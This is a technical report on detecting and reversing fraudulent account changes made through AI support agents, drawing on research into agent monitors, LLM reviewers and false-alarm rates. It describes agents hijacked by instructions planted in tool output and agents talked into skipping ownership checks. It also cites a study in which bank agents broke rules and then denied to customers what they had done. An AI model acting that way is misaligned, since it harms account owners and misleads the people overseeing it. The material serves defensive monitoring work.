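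Splitting the data by date doesn't solve this on its own. In Hendel's data, 95% of the hard drives and 75% of the mortgages had records on both sides of the cut-off date. Using an account's past is legitimate if the detector will have that past in real use, but then the training data must contain only labels that were known at the time. When Hendel applied that restriction to the sepsis records, the inflated score disappeared. For account changes, this means leaving an April theft out of the training data if the owner reported it in June and the test covers May.

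Hendel also found that the hour of the stay and the number of measurements predicted sepsis surprisingly well without any medical values. They scored 0.761 on new patients, and adding the values raised this only to 0.779. A team should make the same comparison before it buys or builds a complicated model. If most of its known thefts come from a single breach, a model could score well by learning the dates of that breach or the build number of the faulty software, and then fail on the next breach. In that case, a simple baseline that uses only the date, the build and the number of recent changes would score almost as well as the full model, which would reveal the problem.

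## Detecting unusual steps by the agent itself

The agent trace records the tool calls that led to an account change, so it can show that the agent skipped a step. In these two invented sessions, a requester who isn't signed in asks the support agent to put a new email address on Maria's account.

Session A:

```
find_account("maria")                 -> account 4471
send_code(4471, address on file)      -> sent
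check_code(4471, requester's code)    -> correct
replace_email(4471, c920…)            -> success
```

Session B:

```
find_account("maria")                 -> account 4471
replace_email(4471, c920…)            -> success
```

Both sessions end with the same call, and a thin log would hold the same line for each. A full log entry would show that the ownership check didn't run in Session B, but only because someone had already given the log a field for it. A detector that compares whole traces with earlier ones can find the missing check without such a field. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this *execution anomaly detection*, which means finding departures from normal or expected behaviour without necessarily explaining them. To explain the departure, an investigator can read the messages in the trace and see whether the requester persuaded the agent to skip the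 check.

The trace has to include the tool calls, because an agent's messages can contradict its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested language models as bank service agents and found 287 episodes in which an agent broke the bank's rules. In 26.1% of these, two language models that reviewed the episodes agreed that the agent had denied the action it had carried out. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired, so someone who read only the conversation would think that nothing had changed.

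### How TraceAegis learns normal behaviour

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs only the order of an agent's tool calls and each tool's input and output, all of which a gateway can record. It doesn't use the agent's prompts or reasoning, so a company could also apply it to an agent whose supplier keeps those secret.

Their main example is a clinic's agent that reads a patient's symptoms. The agent fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks another tool which departments to recommend, and then fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns this pattern from past sessions in three steps:

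1. It sorts the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it had in any session, and an algorithm lowers these numbers until they fit every session. The agent may contact orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round, so both end up on the same level.
2. It splits each session into short sequences, called *execution units*. A session that involved both departments becomes "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".
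3. A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges the rules for identical tool sequences, for example into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis splits a new session in the same way and flags it if any unit has never occurred before. If all the units have occurred before, a language model compares their content with the rules and flags the session if it breaks one, for example by sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

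Session B would fail the order check if the agent had always checked a code before replacing an address during account recovery. Some other detectors, which look for loops or repeated calls, could easily miss the omitted step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omitted step barely changes the shape of a session, because the rest looks like ordinary text and tool use.

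Suppose Session C has the same four calls as Session A, but the agent sends the code to c920…, the requester's new address. The calls are in the normal order, so only the content check could catch this, and only if the learned rule covers where the code is sent.

TraceAegis would need some design changes for this use. The instructions for the content check let an empty value match any condition, so an ownership check that returned nothing could pass. New sessions can add sequences to the profile of normal behaviour but can't remove any, so if the past sessions include a theft, its steps will count as normal until someone rebuilds the profile.

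The service should also keep separate profiles for signed-in users and for account recovery. An agent may correctly skip the emailed code when the owner is already signed in. In a shared profile, those skips would make Session B's sequence look normal even when a stranger makes the request.

### How TraceAegis performed

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car maker. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had a new, malicious sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain.

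They ran TraceAegis with five language models and compared it with the same models working alone. DeepSeek-V3 gave the best result on the clinic data:

| | Clinic, TraceAegis | Clinic, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sequences found, out of 150 | 141 | 120 | 150 | 143 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content found, out of 150 | 148 | 113 | 130 | 84 |
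| Approximate false alarms, out of 300 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 12 |

Liu and colleagues report precision but no false alarm rates, so the rates in the last row are calculated from their scores, which are consistent with a test of 300 normal sessions for each agent. The calculated rates are about 3% and 7%. With the other four models, they range from 1% to 36%, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of model.

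F1 is a common summary score that combines precision with the share of anomalies found and equals 1 for a perfect detector. TraceAegis scored 0.965 on the clinic data with DeepSeek-V3. The score fell to 0.908 without the learned rules and to 0.756 without the division into levels and units.

Half of the sessions in this test were abnormal, a much larger share than at a real service. If TraceAegis had a 3.3% false alarm rate at the example service, it would raise about 3,300 false alarms a day across 100,000 changes. If the service applied it only to the 200 reset links that go to new addresses, staff would get about seven false alarms.

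Liu and colleagues also ran a test at a technology company on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies, including sessions where the agent wrote its report before running a required check. The 94.3% they report as "accuracy" is the share of planted anomalies found, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Neither this test nor the main ones involved account changes, and the paper doesn't give the cost of running the detector.

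### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors, including the one for TraceAegis. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sessions, and no evaluation varied that share.

They then ran their own tests on hijacked agents, meaning agents that followed instructions planted in a tool's output. Even with an AUC of 0.879, one simple detector would raise about twelve false alarms for each attack it detected if 2% of sessions were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only one alert in 250 would be real.

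When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names to simulate an entirely new set of tools, the same detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. A supplier's test scores are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a company's own support agent, and the company should retest the detector whenever the agent gets new tools.

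The detector also needs enough detail about each tool call. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that read the text of tool inputs and outputs with detectors that had only the tool names, the length of each response and a hash of the inputs. The AUC was 0.64 without the text, while the best method with the text reached 0.975, found 93% of the attacks and had a false alarm rate of 7%. Sharif's format for audit trails replaces a tool's arguments with a single hash, so it would give a detector about as little information as Zavrak's detectors had without the text.

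Even with the full text, a detector based on a neural network caught just 21 of 57 cases in which an attacker had changed only a tool's input. This matters for account recovery, where a thief's email address may be the only unusual input in a call. The main dataset covered calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, but had no category for account changes. On a second dataset with shorter sessions, the best method's false alarm rate rose to 27%.

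Raising the alert threshold may do little to reduce false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that its detector assigned a probability of attack above 0.99 to 12 of the 14 false alarms. Some came from routine work, such as installing security patches and inspecting logs, which resembled what an attacker does after a break-in.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review a trace against written instructions. This method requires no record of past sessions, so a service can use it from the first day of a new recovery flow.

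After each step, Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to check whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck with two models, on recorded agent sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark and synthetic ones from the AgentDrift benchmark.

| Reviewing model | Benchmark | Hijacked sessions found | False alarm rate | Precision if 2% are hijacked |
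|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

Claude's false alarm rate was eight times as high on one benchmark as on the other, so a service can't choose a reviewer from a single published figure. Both benchmarks include banking tasks, but the paper doesn't give separate results for account changes.

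AlignmentCheck calls the model once for every step. If sessions at the example service had five steps on average, reviewing all 100,000 changes would take 500,000 calls a day. Reviewing only the 200 reset links sent to new addresses would take 1,000 calls.

AlignmentCheck also makes the wrong comparison for account recovery, because it checks the agent's steps against the user's request. When a thief asks a support agent to put a new email address on an account, the thief is the user, so the change matches the request. The reviewer needs to compare the agent's steps with the service's policy instead.

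*PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a reviewer of this kind. Before each call that would change data, it reads the whole conversation, compares the call with the company's policy and a checklist, and either allows the call or blocks it and names the missing step. One required step is verifying a customer's identity before a refund, so a similar reviewer would probably stop Session B. But *PolicyGuard* assumes an honest user and looks for procedural mistakes, so it might accept a thief's forged staff approval. *trajectory-judge* (2026) also covers refunds. Its reviewers check eight duties, starting with verifying the customer's identity before acting on an order.

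These reviewers can raise many false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a language model and human reviewers judged the same 207 cases for policy violations. The model flagged 38 of the 42 violations that the humans found, but also 121 of the 165 cases that they considered acceptable, a false alarm rate of 73%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites an even less encouraging result by Advani, who tested whether five reviewing models with five prompting strategies could find sessions in a customer-service benchmark where an agent had wrongly appeared to succeed. No combination had an AUC above 0.65.

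A reviewer may do better if ordinary code first summarizes what the agent did. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the reviewing model receives the conversation and, when available, a rule-based summary of the tool calls. It then scores, among other things, whether the agent verified the customer's identity where the policy required it.

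*Think Before You Act* (2026) also uses code to work out the facts a policy depends on before an agent changes a database. It drops any review question that flags too many calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. In account recovery, if a faulty path skipped the ownership check for everyone, the question about ownership would flag a large share of the calls and might be dropped first, even though the violations were real. Someone should read a sample of the flagged calls before removing a question.

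The timing of a review also affects which changes it can prevent. Zavrak's detector works only after a session has ended. *TrajAD* (2026) uses a trained model to check each step and stops the agent before the next one. That could prevent the reset in Maria's case, but her email address would already have changed. A reviewer can prevent the email change only by checking the call before it runs, as in *PolicyGuard*.

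### ProvAgent and behaviour that doesn't fit an identity

*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares what something does with what is normal for its claimed identity. For example, it raises an alert if a program named after the web server nginx starts searching through files. The researchers built it for operating system audit logs, which record programs, files and network connections, and didn't test it on account-support agents.

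The detector represents each program, file or connection as a point, using its name, its operations, their timing and the things it interacts with. Training moves points with the same identity closer together. The detector then finds the centre of each identity's normal points and the smallest radius that contains at least 98% of them. It raises an alert in either of these cases:

```
distance(new point, centre of claimed identity) > radius of claimed identity
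nearest centre belongs to a different identity
```

A service could adapt this method to detect a support agent that starts assigning administrator roles, because the agent would resemble an administrator's agent. The method would be much less useful against someone who tricks a support agent into replacing an email address, because replacing email addresses is part of the agent's normal work.

Yan and colleagues tested the detector on recordings of staged attacks from DARPA, the US military's research agency. This table shows four of the recordings:

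| Recording | Attack-related items found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS E3 | 19 | 53 | 1,941 | 1.0% |
| THEIA E3 | 71 | 47 | 6,574 | 1.1% |
| CADETS E5 | 39 | 84 | 10,272 | 0.4% |
| THEIA E5 | 20 | 49 | 3,131 | 0.6% |

The false alarm rate was below 1% on all four recordings, but attacks were so rare that about 99% of the alerts were still false. Yan and colleagues describe these alerts as high quality, which is fair only compared with some of the alternatives. On CADETS E3, the rival system ThreaTrace raised 252,117 false alarms, while another, Orthrus, found 10 attack-related items with no false alarms. The results for another recording seem to contain an error, because ProvAgent and a third rival have identical counts in every column.

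In a second stage, several language-model agents investigate the alerts, compare them with normal behaviour and look for related activity. Across the attacks examined, this stage raised the number of attack indicators found by 160.7%. Processing three days of THEIA E3 logs cost $1.21 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $9.38 with GPT-5.2, and the cheapest test cost $0.06 a day.

When Yan and colleagues removed the examples of normal behaviour from this stage, the investigation never finished, because the reviewing agent kept confirming harmless events as attacks. Language models that review account changes may make the same mistake, so showing them similar legitimate sessions for comparison is worthwhile.

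### Microsoft Entra ID Protection for agents

Microsoft sells a product that monitors the sign-ins and access of agents registered in Entra. It learns a baseline of each agent's normal activity and marks the agent as risky when it detects suspicious behaviour. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections:

| Detection | What triggers it | What it could reveal about account changes |
|---|---|---|
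| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access | A reporting agent that starts editing the user directory |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | A script that uses the agent's login |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it isn't authorized to use | Someone trying out a stolen token |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user already marked as risky | A thief who directs an agent through an employee's login |
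| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | Nothing new, since a person has already found the problem |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches an attack pattern known to Microsoft | A known method of attack |

The product would probably not distinguish Session A from Session B, because the same agent could sign in once and use the same directory in both, and the detections don't cover the order of steps within a conversation. Microsoft's documentation gives no false alarm rates.

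All six detections run *offline*, meaning Microsoft calculates the risk after the sign-in. Microsoft says in its general documentation from June 2026 that offline detections take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. Those figures are for user and sign-in risks, but they probably apply to agents too. In the invented theft of Maria's account, the reset link went out 41 seconds after the email address changed. An alert two days later could help staff find other accounts that the agent had changed, but would come too late to stop the theft.

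### When a faulty flow looks normal

Trace detection has little chance of finding a theft if the recovery flow takes the owner and an impostor through the same steps. If Meta's description of the Instagram breach is accurate, an owner with a new email address and a thief would have received a reset link the same way, so a detector trained on that flow would have found nothing unusual.

A reviewer that knows the policy may also miss the fault. Meta's address comparison was probably part of the service's code rather than a separate tool call, so the trace might not show that it was missing. The tool should therefore return the result of every internal check, including "not run". The service should also list the checks its policy requires, because a detector can't learn about a check that has never run.

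Even if every check works, a thief with a stolen recovery code can leave the same trace as the owner. Attackers may also adapt to a detector, but only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited had tested for this.

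## Acting on an alert before harm is done

An alert protects an account only if the service acts on it before the thief has used the account. Four delays have to fit into the time between the illegitimate change and the harm:

`logging delay + analysis + review + response < time from change to harm`

The detection delay is the logging delay, which ends when the log entry reaches the detector, plus the analysis time, which ends when the detector raises an alert. Review time includes the time an alert waits for someone to read it. The response ends when it takes effect on the account.

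In the invented theft of Maria's account, the reset link went out 41 seconds after the thief replaced her email address. Suppose he signs in 90 seconds after replacing it. The table compares three ways of catching him, and its figures are also invented.

| Stage | Automatic rule | Alert to staff on duty | Count at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging delay | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
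| Analysis | 0.2 seconds | 5 seconds | About 15 hours |
| Review | None | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Response | 0.5 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 1 second | About 22 minutes | About 15 hours |

Only the automatic rule is fast enough, because staff can't review an alert in 90 seconds. The service can give them more time with a *hold*, a waiting period before a requested change takes effect. If the new address starts working only after 24 hours, staff can act on the alert and even on the midnight count. Some of Microsoft's offline detections can take up to 48 hours, which would be too late even with this hold.

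### The Twitter takeover of July 2020

In July 2020, attackers used Twitter's internal support tools to change email addresses and login details on prominent accounts. No AI was involved, but the tools gave the attackers much the same power over accounts that a support agent has. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* summarizes the investigation by the New York Department of Financial Services. The times below are US Eastern and come from BTW Media's *The console behind the public conversation*, which relies mainly on the department's report.

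| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July, afternoon | Callers posing as Twitter's IT staff direct employees to a fake login page |
| 15 July, just before 2:00 p.m. | Stolen accounts with short usernames post pictures of an internal tool |
| 3:18 p.m. | Takeovers of cryptocurrency companies' accounts begin; Twitter is already investigating suspicious calls and logins |
| 4:17 to 6:05 p.m. | Accounts of politicians, celebrities and large companies post a bitcoin scam |
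| 5:45 p.m. | Twitter publicly acknowledges the incident |
| 6:18 p.m. | Twitter starts to block many verified accounts from tweeting or changing passwords |
| 8:41 p.m. | Twitter says that most accounts can tweet again |

Twitter began investigating at least three hours before it restricted accounts, which means much of the delay came after the first warning. According to SecurityWeek, some employees had also reported the calls to the company's fraud monitoring team. If they did so on 14 July, Twitter had a warning almost a day before the pictures appeared. Neither warning necessarily pointed to the support tools, and Twitter's internal alerts aren't public, so it is unclear how much time the company spent on review and how much on response.

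The length of the delay also depends on which event it is measured from. Krebs on Security (2020) dated the first public signs to around 3 p.m., when the account of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance posted a scam message. Twitter restricted accounts a little over three hours after that post and more than four hours after the pictures of the internal tool appeared.

According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the attackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of 7. Once an attacker has read private messages, the service can't undo it, though it can delete false tweets. Waiting for visible misuse may therefore be too late, so the response to an alert has to take effect before the attacker first signs in.

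To contain the attack, Twitter withdrew employees' access to internal systems and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. By 17 July it had unlocked most of them. It also restricted tweeting, which affected users who had nothing to do with the attack. The National Weather Service couldn't send a tornado advisory from its account, according to a WIRED report cited by BTW Media. A log of the tool and employee login used for each change could have helped Twitter restrict fewer accounts, if it still trusted the log while attackers were inside its systems.

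### How many alerts are real

An automatic response is fast, but it also affects every honest owner whom the detector flags by mistake. Suppose 450 of the example service's 100,000 daily changes are illegitimate, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 405 thefts and wrongly flags about 995 of the 99,550 legitimate changes:

`precision = 405 / (405 + 995) = 29%`

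The next table repeats the calculation with fewer thefts and a lower false alarm rate.

| Illegitimate changes a day | False alarm rate | Thefts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1% | 405 | 995 | 29% |
| 450 | 0.1% | 405 | 100 | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |

With 5 thefts a day instead of 450, precision falls from 29% to 0.4%, even though the detector hasn't changed. This is the *base rate* problem. When thefts are rare, even a small share of the legitimate changes outnumbers them. To reach 50% precision with 5 thefts a day, the detector could flag no more than about one legitimate change in 22,000.

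Checking fewer changes helps more than modestly improving the detector. Suppose all 5 thefts are among the 200 reset links that go to new addresses, and the service runs the detector only on those. The honest owners in this group look more like thieves than most users do, so the false alarm rate might be much higher, say 10%. The detector then raises about 20 false alarms a day and catches 4.5 thefts, so its precision is 19%.

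### Which response an alert justifies

A response is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes honest owners. If *H* is the harm from one theft and *C* is the cost of the response to one honest owner, the lowest precision that justifies the response is:

`precision = C / (C + H)`

Suppose a stolen account causes its owner 40 hours of trouble. Providing extra proof takes an honest owner five minutes, and a one-day hold causes four hours of trouble. A refusal that leaves no other route to recovery causes 40 hours of trouble, because the owner loses the account just as a theft victim would. All these figures are invented.

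| Response | Lowest precision that justifies it | Alerts from the previous table that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Extra proof | 0.2% | All |
| Day's hold | 9% | 29% and 80% |
| Refusal with no other route | 50% | 80% |

At 80% precision, refusing flagged changes still blocks about 100 honest owners a day, so the service should offer them a slower way to make the change, which also makes a mistaken refusal less harmful. A broken invariant can justify refusing a change even when thefts are very rare.

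An alert with 0.4% precision justifies, at most, asking the requester for extra proof. If the requester can't give any, the service should let the change through and have staff review it. At ten minutes each, about 1,000 alerts a day take 167 hours of staff time, or 37 hours for every theft found. Staff should start with the highest-scoring alerts and the most valuable accounts, and accept that they won't read the rest.

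The formula gives too low a threshold if the response often fails. If a hold stops only 80% of thieves, *H* should be 32 hours instead of 40, which raises the threshold for a hold from 9% to 11%.

The service can also use the number of alerts to decide when a stronger response is justified. The detector with the 1% false alarm rate raises about 1,000 alerts on a day with 5 thefts and 1,400 on a day with 450. The extra 400 are a sign of a possible attack, so the service could start holding changes it would otherwise only review. It should end those holds when the count returns to normal, since by then almost everyone waiting will be an honest owner.

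### What each response costs

| Response | Speed | How to reverse it | Burden on an honest owner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra proof | Seconds | Nothing to reverse | Minutes, if the owner still has the proof | A thief with a stolen recovery code passes |
| Hold | Immediate | Release the change | Usually a day's wait | The old contact point may be dead |
| Notice to the old contact point with an undo link | Seconds to send, often hours to be read | Repeat the change after a new check | None, unless the owner clicks by mistake | The harm may come first |
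| Ending sessions | Seconds to minutes | The owner signs in again | A new sign-in on every device | A thief who knows the new password does the same |
| Stopping one agent tool for everyone | Seconds, if a switch exists | Turn the tool back on | Everyone who needs the tool waits | Links already sent still work |

During a **hold** on a contact change, the service has to keep using the old contact point and send no codes to the new one. It should tell the owner about the request through every contact point that was on file when it arrived. The agent must not be able to shorten the hold, because a thief could persuade it to do so.

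Holding only the changes that the detector flags can stop almost as many thefts as holding every change, while delaying far fewer honest owners. Suppose 80% of real owners read the notice and object within a day. If the example service holds all 200 links, it stops 4 of the 5 thefts on average and makes 195 honest owners wait. If it holds only the flagged links, it stops 3.6 thefts on average and makes about 20 honest owners wait. But a hold does little for owners who no longer read the old mailbox, so it will often fail against a thief who prefers abandoned accounts.

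An **undo link** needs similar care because it is a way into the account. If an owner replaced an email address because a thief had broken into that mailbox, the thief could use the link in the notice to get back in. The link should therefore let the recipient freeze the account and start a new ownership check, but not take control of it. The freeze should wait until the recipient presses a confirmation button on the linked page, because some mail filters open every link to look for malware.

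Staff have to end sessions late in the response, because a thief whose address is still on the account can request another reset after being signed out. They should first freeze further changes, cancel outstanding links and restore the old contact details. They can then invalidate the password, the sessions and the tokens that delegated agents hold.

Stopping one tool can be the least disruptive response to a large attack. If thieves send 450 reset links a day to new addresses, stopping that kind of link for an hour prevents about 19 thefts and delays about 8 honest owners. Stopping the whole recovery chat, which makes 9,800 changes a day, would delay about 400. Because the narrower stop delays so few owners, software can apply it automatically when an hourly limit is exceeded, and staff can decide afterwards whether to lift it. The switch has to be in the tool itself, because telling the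 agent not to use the tool would not stop anyone who can call it directly.

### Recovery notices under NIST SP 800-63B-4

NIST's authentication guideline, SP 800-63B-4, supports several of these responses but leaves most of the timing to the provider. NIST acknowledges that account recovery may involve "extended waiting times", so a hold is compatible with the guideline. When someone adds a login factor, the provider must notify the account owner by a route independent of that transaction.

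NIST has a rule for recovery notices to users who have only one email address. If the recovery code went to the only notification address on the account besides the postal address, the provider must also send a letter to the postal address. Many online services don't have a user's postal address, and a letter takes days, so this rule helps the owner discover a theft more than prevent one. Providers can add an undo link to the instructions that NIST requires in each notice.

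NIST requires providers to suspend, invalidate or destroy a compromised login factor "promptly", and recommends that they set their own time limits for doing so. To make reporting easier, it allows an owner to report a lost factor after signing in with just one backup factor. It also considers it usually worse to leave a compromised factor active than to invalidate a sound one by mistake. That judgement applies to a factor that someone has reported or the provider has found to be compromised, so it doesn't justify locking every account flagged by a detector with 0.4% precision.

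Providers may also suspend a factor temporarily. NIST recommends restoring it once the owner signs in with another valid factor and asks for it back. After a suspected takeover, providers should accept only factors that were on the account before the suspicious change, because the attacker may have added one.

### Telling other services

A thief who controls one account may be able to use it to enter others. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals and Events WG* points out that people usually register for all their services with a few email addresses and that some sign in to one service through another. If Maria uses her account at the example service to sign in to a photo site, the photo site has a reason to know about the new email address.

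Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes three specifications for sharing security events. The Shared Signals Framework covers delivery, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts. Each message identifies the sender, the intended recipient, the time, the account and the type of event. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) defines the account events. It leaves the recipient to decide how to react, and the last column below gives possible reactions.

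| RISC event | What it reports | What the photo site could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery activated | Someone started a recovery flow | Ask for extra proof before sensitive changes |
| Recovery information changed | A recovery detail changed, for example an added or removed email address | Hold changes to Maria's contact points for a day |
| Identifier changed | An email address or phone number has a new value | Check whether its own record is out of date |
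| Account disabled, with the reason "hijacking" | The sender disabled the account after a takeover | End sessions that began through that account |

If the thief replaces Maria's email address, the example service should send "recovery information changed". Scurtescu and colleagues reserve "identifier changed" for the organisation that controls the identifier, which for an email address is the mail provider.

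The recovery events have no further fields, so the photo site would learn that some recovery detail had changed, but not whether an AI system had changed it or what proof the requester had given.

Users should be able to opt out of this sharing, but a thief could try to opt out first. The specification therefore has an intermediate state in which events continue for a time after an opt-out request. It doesn't set how long this lasts.

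False alarms can also spread through these messages. If the example service reported all 1,000 of its daily false alarms as hijackings, other services might lock those owners out too. A safer approach is to report a completed change immediately but give "hijacking" as the reason only after confirming the theft. The sender can later report that it has re-enabled the account, but the recipient must reverse its own response.

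### The No Kings suspension of 17 October 2026

A false alarm at Meta shows how a strong automatic response can harm an honest user. At around 1:30 p.m. Eastern time on 17 October 2026, Meta's systems suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. The coalition was holding a nationwide early-voting event at the time. According to the No Kings Coalition's (2026) letter to Meta, the page became visible again at 3:03 p.m., after about an hour and a half, but administrators couldn't get in until 5:41 p.m., more than four hours after the suspension. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*, puts the return of full access at 5:33 p.m.

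Meta changed its explanation within a day. On 17 October its spokesman Andy Stone attributed the suspension to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition objected that it had posted only a handful of times. On 18 October, Stone said reading activity had mainly triggered the suspension. A tool built on Anthropic's Claude had read profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot traffic. He apologised and said an automated review had identified the mistake about an hour later.

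The Claude tool was reading, and nothing in Meta's explanation suggests that it changed the account. The only known change was the suspension, which Meta's system made. The case is therefore evidence about false alarms and slow reversal, not about detecting changes that AI systems make to contact points or login factors.

Early reports did not identify who had run the tool. *No Kings says Meta does not plan to change policy*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica report, reports that the coalition's social media team later said it had used Claude to search for keywords and hashtags. It also reports that Ars Technica found no evidence of a request from the Trump administration or of a political motive among Meta's staff.

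Several technical questions are still open:

- Meta hasn't explained what "normal" meant. Stone's phrase "sharply increased (~4x volume)", quoted in The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*, suggests a comparison with the account's own earlier activity. An organisation could easily exceed its ordinary rate on its busiest day of the year.
- It is unclear why Meta's system removed the page instead of slowing the requests or asking an administrator for proof. Either would have dealt with the reading and left the page online.
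- Meta said that restoring administrators' access took additional time, but its published explanation doesn't identify the cause. The review that restored the page evidently didn't restore their logins.
- The public doesn't know whether the account had extra protection. The New Republic's *Van Hollen Demands Answers From Zuckerberg Over No Kings Accounts* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked why it wasn't in Meta's cross-check programme, which can require human review before a restriction.

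The co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board said that safeguards should have caught the mistake, according to National Herald's *US senators question Meta over No Kings Instagram shutdown*. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta also blamed system errors for that autumn's restrictions on Brazilian President Lula's campaign and a Florida Senate candidate. UA.News reports that Meta told the coalition on 30 October that it had no plans to change the policy behind such restrictions.

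### Cleaning up after an attack

Once a service has stopped a faulty tool, it has to find and repair the accounts that thieves changed. Staff should start by searching the log for entries from the same code path and software build, or for every entry whose address comparison is "not run". If some of the path's log entries are missing, staff need the database's change stream to find the accounts involved. They can then search other accounts for the thieves' contact details, devices and sessions, because a thief may have used a different path for other victims.

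The service should cancel outstanding reset links and codes for all these accounts at once, as Meta did after the Instagram breach. Legitimate owners can request new links through a secure process. Restoring contact points requires more care, as this invented history of Maria's account illustrates.

| Time | Change | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | Email address replaced | 3fa1… | c920… |
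| 09:16:30 | Phone number removed | 7d02… | None |
| 09:20:12 | Email address replaced | c920… | e77b… |

If staff undo only the latest change, the account goes back to c920…, which also belongs to the thief. They have to restore the values from just before the first illegitimate change, which are 3fa1… and 7d02…. They should also remove any recovery codes, login factors and agent permissions that the thief has added since then.

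A script can propose these restorations, but it shouldn't apply them to every account that used the faulty path. An honest owner may have come through the same path because the old mailbox no longer existed, and restoring that address would lock the owner out again. The service could sort the accounts as follows:

| What the log shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody used the reset link, and no contact point changed | Cancel the link and tell the owner |
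| Someone used the link, then signed in on a device with years of history on the account | Keep the new address for now and ask the owner to confirm it |
| Someone used the link on a new device, then removed a login factor | Freeze the account, restore the old values and contact the owner |
| The evidence is mixed | Freeze changes and require proof tied to something that was on the account before the attack |

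Staff should log each restoration as a new entry with its own policy name and a link to the change it reverses. They should keep the original entries, which they may need if a second person claims the account. Without the separate policy name, restoring thousands of email addresses in one afternoon would look like another attack and trigger a false alert, and detectors would learn to treat such bursts as normal.

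### Testing the whole response with a drill

In a drill, the service can test the delays by planting harmless illegitimate changes in its own accounts. These test accounts need realistic ages, devices and histories, or the detectors may treat them differently from real ones. Their email addresses and phone numbers should belong to the service, and no messages about them should go to other companies.

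1. The organisers choose changes that the rules and detectors should catch, such as a reset link to an unknown address, and spread them over every code path.
2. They record each change and its exact time in a list that neither the detectors nor the staff on duty can see. At least one manager knows about the drill and can stop it.
3. They make the changes at irregular times, including nights and weekends, since a team may respond in minutes at noon and in hours at 3 a.m.
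4. For each change, they note when the log entry arrived, when the alert fired, when someone read it, and when the account was back to its earlier state.
5. If no alert arrives within a set time, they complain through the public support route, as a real owner would, and measure how long the repair takes from there.

The results of an invented drill might look like this:

| Planted change | Number | Missed | Median detection delay | Longest detection delay | Median time to reversal |
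|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset link to an unknown address, by email | 20 | 0 | 1 second | 2 seconds | None needed; the rule refused the link |
| Reset link to an unknown number, by text message | 20 | 20 | No alert | No alert | 31 hours after the complaint |
| New email address, then a reset | 20 | 1 | 40 seconds | 9 minutes | 2 hours |
| Reset, then removal of a phone number | 20 | 3 | 2 minutes | 7 hours | 5 hours |

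The text messages bypassed the rule in the mail system. The detection delays cover only the changes that the detectors caught, so they have to be reported with the number of missed changes. Otherwise, a detector that catches only the easy cases will seem fast.

A detector that catches all twenty planted changes may still miss others. If its miss rate were 14%, it would catch all twenty about one time in twenty. By the same standard, catching all of sixty planted changes rules out a miss rate above about 5%.

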